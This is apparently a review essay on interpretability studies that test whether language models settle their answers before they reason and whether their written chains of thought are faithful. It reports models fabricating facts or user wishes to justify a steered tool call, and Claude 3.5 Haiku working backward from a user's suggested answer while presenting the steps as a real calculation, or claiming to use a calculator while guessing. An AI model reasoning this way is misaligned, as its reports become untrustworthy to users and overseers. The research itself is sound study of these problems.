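In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes on two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each prompt contained a request and a list of software tools, and the model had to decide whether to call one. Just before the first reasoning token, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL.

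The predictions became less accurate about 5% of the way through the reasoning but were almost perfect by the end. The early prediction agreed with the final one more than 80% of the time. In the other cases, either the probe was wrong at first or the model changed course.

The probe may have detected either a decision or something simpler about the prompt. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, and some BFCL prompts list only tools that don't fit the request. The model's activations would probably reflect the lack of a suitable tool even if the model hadn't decided what to do. The main results don't include a classifier given only the prompt's text, which would show how much of the decision could be predicted from the wording.

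The researchers tested whether the direction affects behaviour by steering 100 cases each way for each model and benchmark. The table shows how often the strongest steering changed the decision when reasoning was on.

| Model and benchmark | From calling a tool to not calling (%) | From not calling to calling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
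| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the decisions, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the network in general.

In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the same problem, then reasoned that the user might want the volume at 100 and called the tool. Two language models judged how steering had changed the reasoning. They agreed on 58 When2Call cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts or user wishes, and in the other 5 it had dismissed a problem it had noticed.

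Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can encode a choice before they deliberate, and that the written reasoning often rationalises a choice forced by steering. The steering results are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The researchers derived the steering direction from activations before the reasoning, but they also applied it while the model wrote. Steering could therefore have changed the argument, which then changed the decision.

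Qwen3-4B's results with reasoning off are consistent with that. The strongest steering changed 18% to 29% of decisions, compared with 26% to 62% with reasoning on. If the reasoning only justified a settled choice, turning it on shouldn't make the choice easier to change. But longer outputs also give the steering more tokens to act on, which could explain the difference.

### Answers that precede the steps

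Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for answers that form before the written reasoning in five instruction-trained models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their prompts had four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". A probe used the activations at that colon to predict the yes-or-no answer the model would give after its reasoning. The table averages the results over the five models.

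| Task | Accuracy, direct (%) | Accuracy, with steps (%) | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 85.8 | 85.6 | 0.996 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 78.4 | 79.6 | 0.996 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 72.2 | 81.5 | 0.910 |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 68.6 | 78.2 | 0.748 |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where writing out steps helped most. Cox and colleagues take this as a sign that the models work out those answers while writing. The averages support this only loosely, because steps helped almost as much on the sport questions, where the probes predicted the answers much better. Gemma 2 9B is also an exception. It gained 24 points from steps on logical deduction, more than any other model, but its probe had the highest AUC on that task, at 0.878.

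An answer that can be predicted before the reasoning begins can still change. On the anachronism questions, the probes predicted answers almost perfectly from the activations at that point, yet replacing the reasoning with a misleading version changed more than half of the answers that each model had originally got right.

Steering along the probe's direction also changed answers, and did so more often than steering by the same amount in random directions. This comparison is needed because strong enough steering in any direction can damage the model's reasoning, and a damaged model that guesses between two options will change its answer about half the time. With random directions, the share of changed answers did level off at around 50%.

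When steered, the model often supported the new answer with a false claim. In one example, it justified a sentence about Lionel Messi by describing him as a basketball player. In other cases, it stated true facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

Cox and colleagues argue that the second pattern shows that the answer bypasses the written reasoning. But they steered every token the model wrote, including the answer, so the steering could have changed the answer directly. They acknowledge this and don't claim to have edited an earlier commitment. Stopping the steering before the model states its answer would help separate these two explanations.

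Steering seldom changed the answer in the one reasoning model they tried, whether they used the probe's direction or random directions. Esakkiraja and colleagues did change decisions in reasoning models, but they used different models and studied decisions about tools. It is therefore unclear whether reasoning models are harder to steer in general.

### Early answers in large reasoning models

Large reasoning models also often have an early answer, especially on easy questions. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. They used questions from MMLU and the harder GPQA Diamond, and predicted each final answer from part of the reasoning in three ways:

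- a probe on the activations up to that point
- a prompt that made the model answer immediately
- another language model that read the text and reported an answer only if the reasoning had indicated one

Probes that used one token's activations did little better than chance. The probes that worked used a weighted combination of activations from all the tokens so far, with weights learned in training. So simple probes, which work just before the reasoning begins, don't work at arbitrary points in a long chain.

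On MMLU, the probe predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the reader of the text could. On GPQA Diamond, the probe and the reader both began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between the slopes of the two accuracy curves, which is close to 0 when the curves rise together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker for that model.

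Reasoning has been called performative when the model is already confident in its answer but keeps writing without saying so. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer at least 90% confidence from beginning to end. On a question about the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction hardly changed.

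"Performative" is a strong word for this, because an answer with 90% confidence is still wrong about one time in ten, and further checking can be useful. Stopping DeepSeek-R1's MMLU reasoning as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens but kept only 97% of the accuracy. The remaining text therefore had a small benefit, although it may not have been worth the extra tokens.

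Later steps sometimes changed the answer, so a confident early prediction from the probe did not always match the model's final answer. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. It first leaned towards the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached about 90%. At step 38, the model wrote that the two versions differ, and both the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed.

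DeepSeek-R1 also wrote remarks that signalled reconsideration, backtracking or a sudden realisation about half as often in the consistently confident responses, at 0.020 per step compared with 0.045 in the others. This suggests that such remarks usually reflect real uncertainty. Their timing is less informative, because whether they came before or after a change in the probe's prediction varied with the model, dataset and test settings.

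### Information the model may not use

A probe can also succeed by detecting how hard the question is. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to predict whether a chain of thought would end in the correct answer to a mathematics problem. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. The probes were 60% to 76.4% accurate before the first reasoning token.

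Afzal and colleagues included the comparison that the tool study lacked. They trained the same kind of classifier on output from BERT, a separate language model that received the text but not the tested model's activations. This classifier was only 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points less accurate than the one trained on activations, depending on the model and dataset. The activations seem to contain some extra information, but the wording of the problem predicts much of a chain's chance of success.

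Even when the network contains the information, intervening on it may not help. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters to play Countdown by writing out a search, including dead ends. In an example search, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. The search tries 6 × 75 = 450, goes back, and then finds 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425. A program can work out exactly whether the target is still reachable from each position in the game.

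The probes predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUC of about 0.94 by the end of the search. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because by then the text largely shows whether the search has succeeded. But the probes were also well above chance early in the search.

Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model along directions built in three ways, one of which was to optimise the direction itself to make correct answers more probable. None of the directions consistently improved the model's reasoning, which shows that a direction can be predictive without being useful for steering. The model might still use the information in a way that adding a single direction can't reproduce, and this small network may not behave like a large one.

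### Three chains traced in one model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model without built-in reasoning. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph links Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin, and also links Dallas directly to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento, so it had used an intermediate step without writing it down.

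They applied the same method to three written calculations:

| What the model had to calculate | What its text claimed | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| √0.64 | It worked out the root | It used the square root of 64, so the text was faithful |
| cos(23423) | It used a calculator | No sign of a real calculation, so it was probably guessing |
| cos(23423), after the user suggested a final answer | It worked out the cosine, then multiplied it by 5 | It worked backwards from the suggestion |

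In the last case, the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and gotten 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backward from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 ÷ 5. The real value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians. To a reader, the model would appear to have calculated its way to the user's answer.

Lindsey and colleagues checked this by suppressing the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5. Each change made the model less likely to write 0.8. They also changed the user's suggestion, and the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new number. With √0.64, the model kept the right answer whatever the user suggested, although it sometimes expressed doubt about it. Testing different suggestions requires only prompts and outputs, so the results support the finding even if the graph is incomplete.

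The graphs give much more detail than a hint test, but they cover only three hand-picked prompts on one model, and the researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find. They say their graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. The study therefore shows that all three kinds of reasoning can occur, but not how often they do.

A graph also explains only part of an output. The replacement network doesn't fully match the original, so each graph includes "error nodes" for the difference, and nobody can interpret those. In the calculator example, the model might have done some calculation that the graph missed. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model used the suggestion.

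### What the trigger phrase changes

Researchers have also looked inside models to find out what "Let's think step by step" does. *A Hopfieldian View-based Interpretation for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the Hopfieldian view from neuroscience. This view explains thinking as movement between states of combined activity across many neurons, without tracing the connections between individual neurons. On this account, the phrase is a stimulus that moves the model's activations towards a state associated with careful reasoning.

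Their method has two parts. To find the direction of the movement, they:

1. give the model pairs of prompts, for example with and without the phrase
2. record the activations at the last token of each prompt
3. subtract one set of activations from the other
4. find the main direction along which these differences vary, using a standard statistical method called principal component analysis

Hu and colleagues then add this direction to the activations at chosen layers while the model answers a question. They also use it to score each part of a written solution, and mark low-scoring parts as possible errors. In tests on seven datasets, they report that the method can locate mistakes and guide the model back to correct reasoning.

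The account describes the phrase's effect more than it explains it. Any words that change a model's output must also change its activations, so a difference is expected. Part of that difference may reflect the added words rather than a readiness to reason. A harder test would be whether the direction explains why "Let's think step by step" did so much better than "Let's think" on the same problems.

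If the right change to its activations is enough, a model should reason better without any prompting phrase. Højer and colleagues tried this in 2025 with a method that *ThoughtProbe* (2025) later used as a baseline. The method averages a model's activations separately over positive and negative responses, then adds the difference between the two averages to the activations while the model answers a plain question. Like decoding methods that find reasoning chains without a prompting phrase, this tests whether the model can already reason in the required way.

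*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tries to get the benefit of step-by-step reasoning without having the model write the steps. Earlier experiments on GSM8K had copied activations from a chain of thought into a run where the model had to answer the same question directly. Some of these activations led the model to the right answer even when the original chain had ended in a wrong one. The new method averages the activations that worked, subtracts the average of those that didn't, and uses the result as a direction for that question. It recovered the correct answer on most of the questions the model had got wrong both with and without written steps.

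These results suggest that a chain can contain the information needed for a correct answer and still end in a wrong one. They don't yet provide a way to solve new problems, because telling which activations worked requires knowing the right answer. A probe could predict whether an activation would work from a single token's activations, which might remove that requirement. Trying many activations from one chain also gives the model many attempts, so a fair comparison would allow ordinary sampling the same number.
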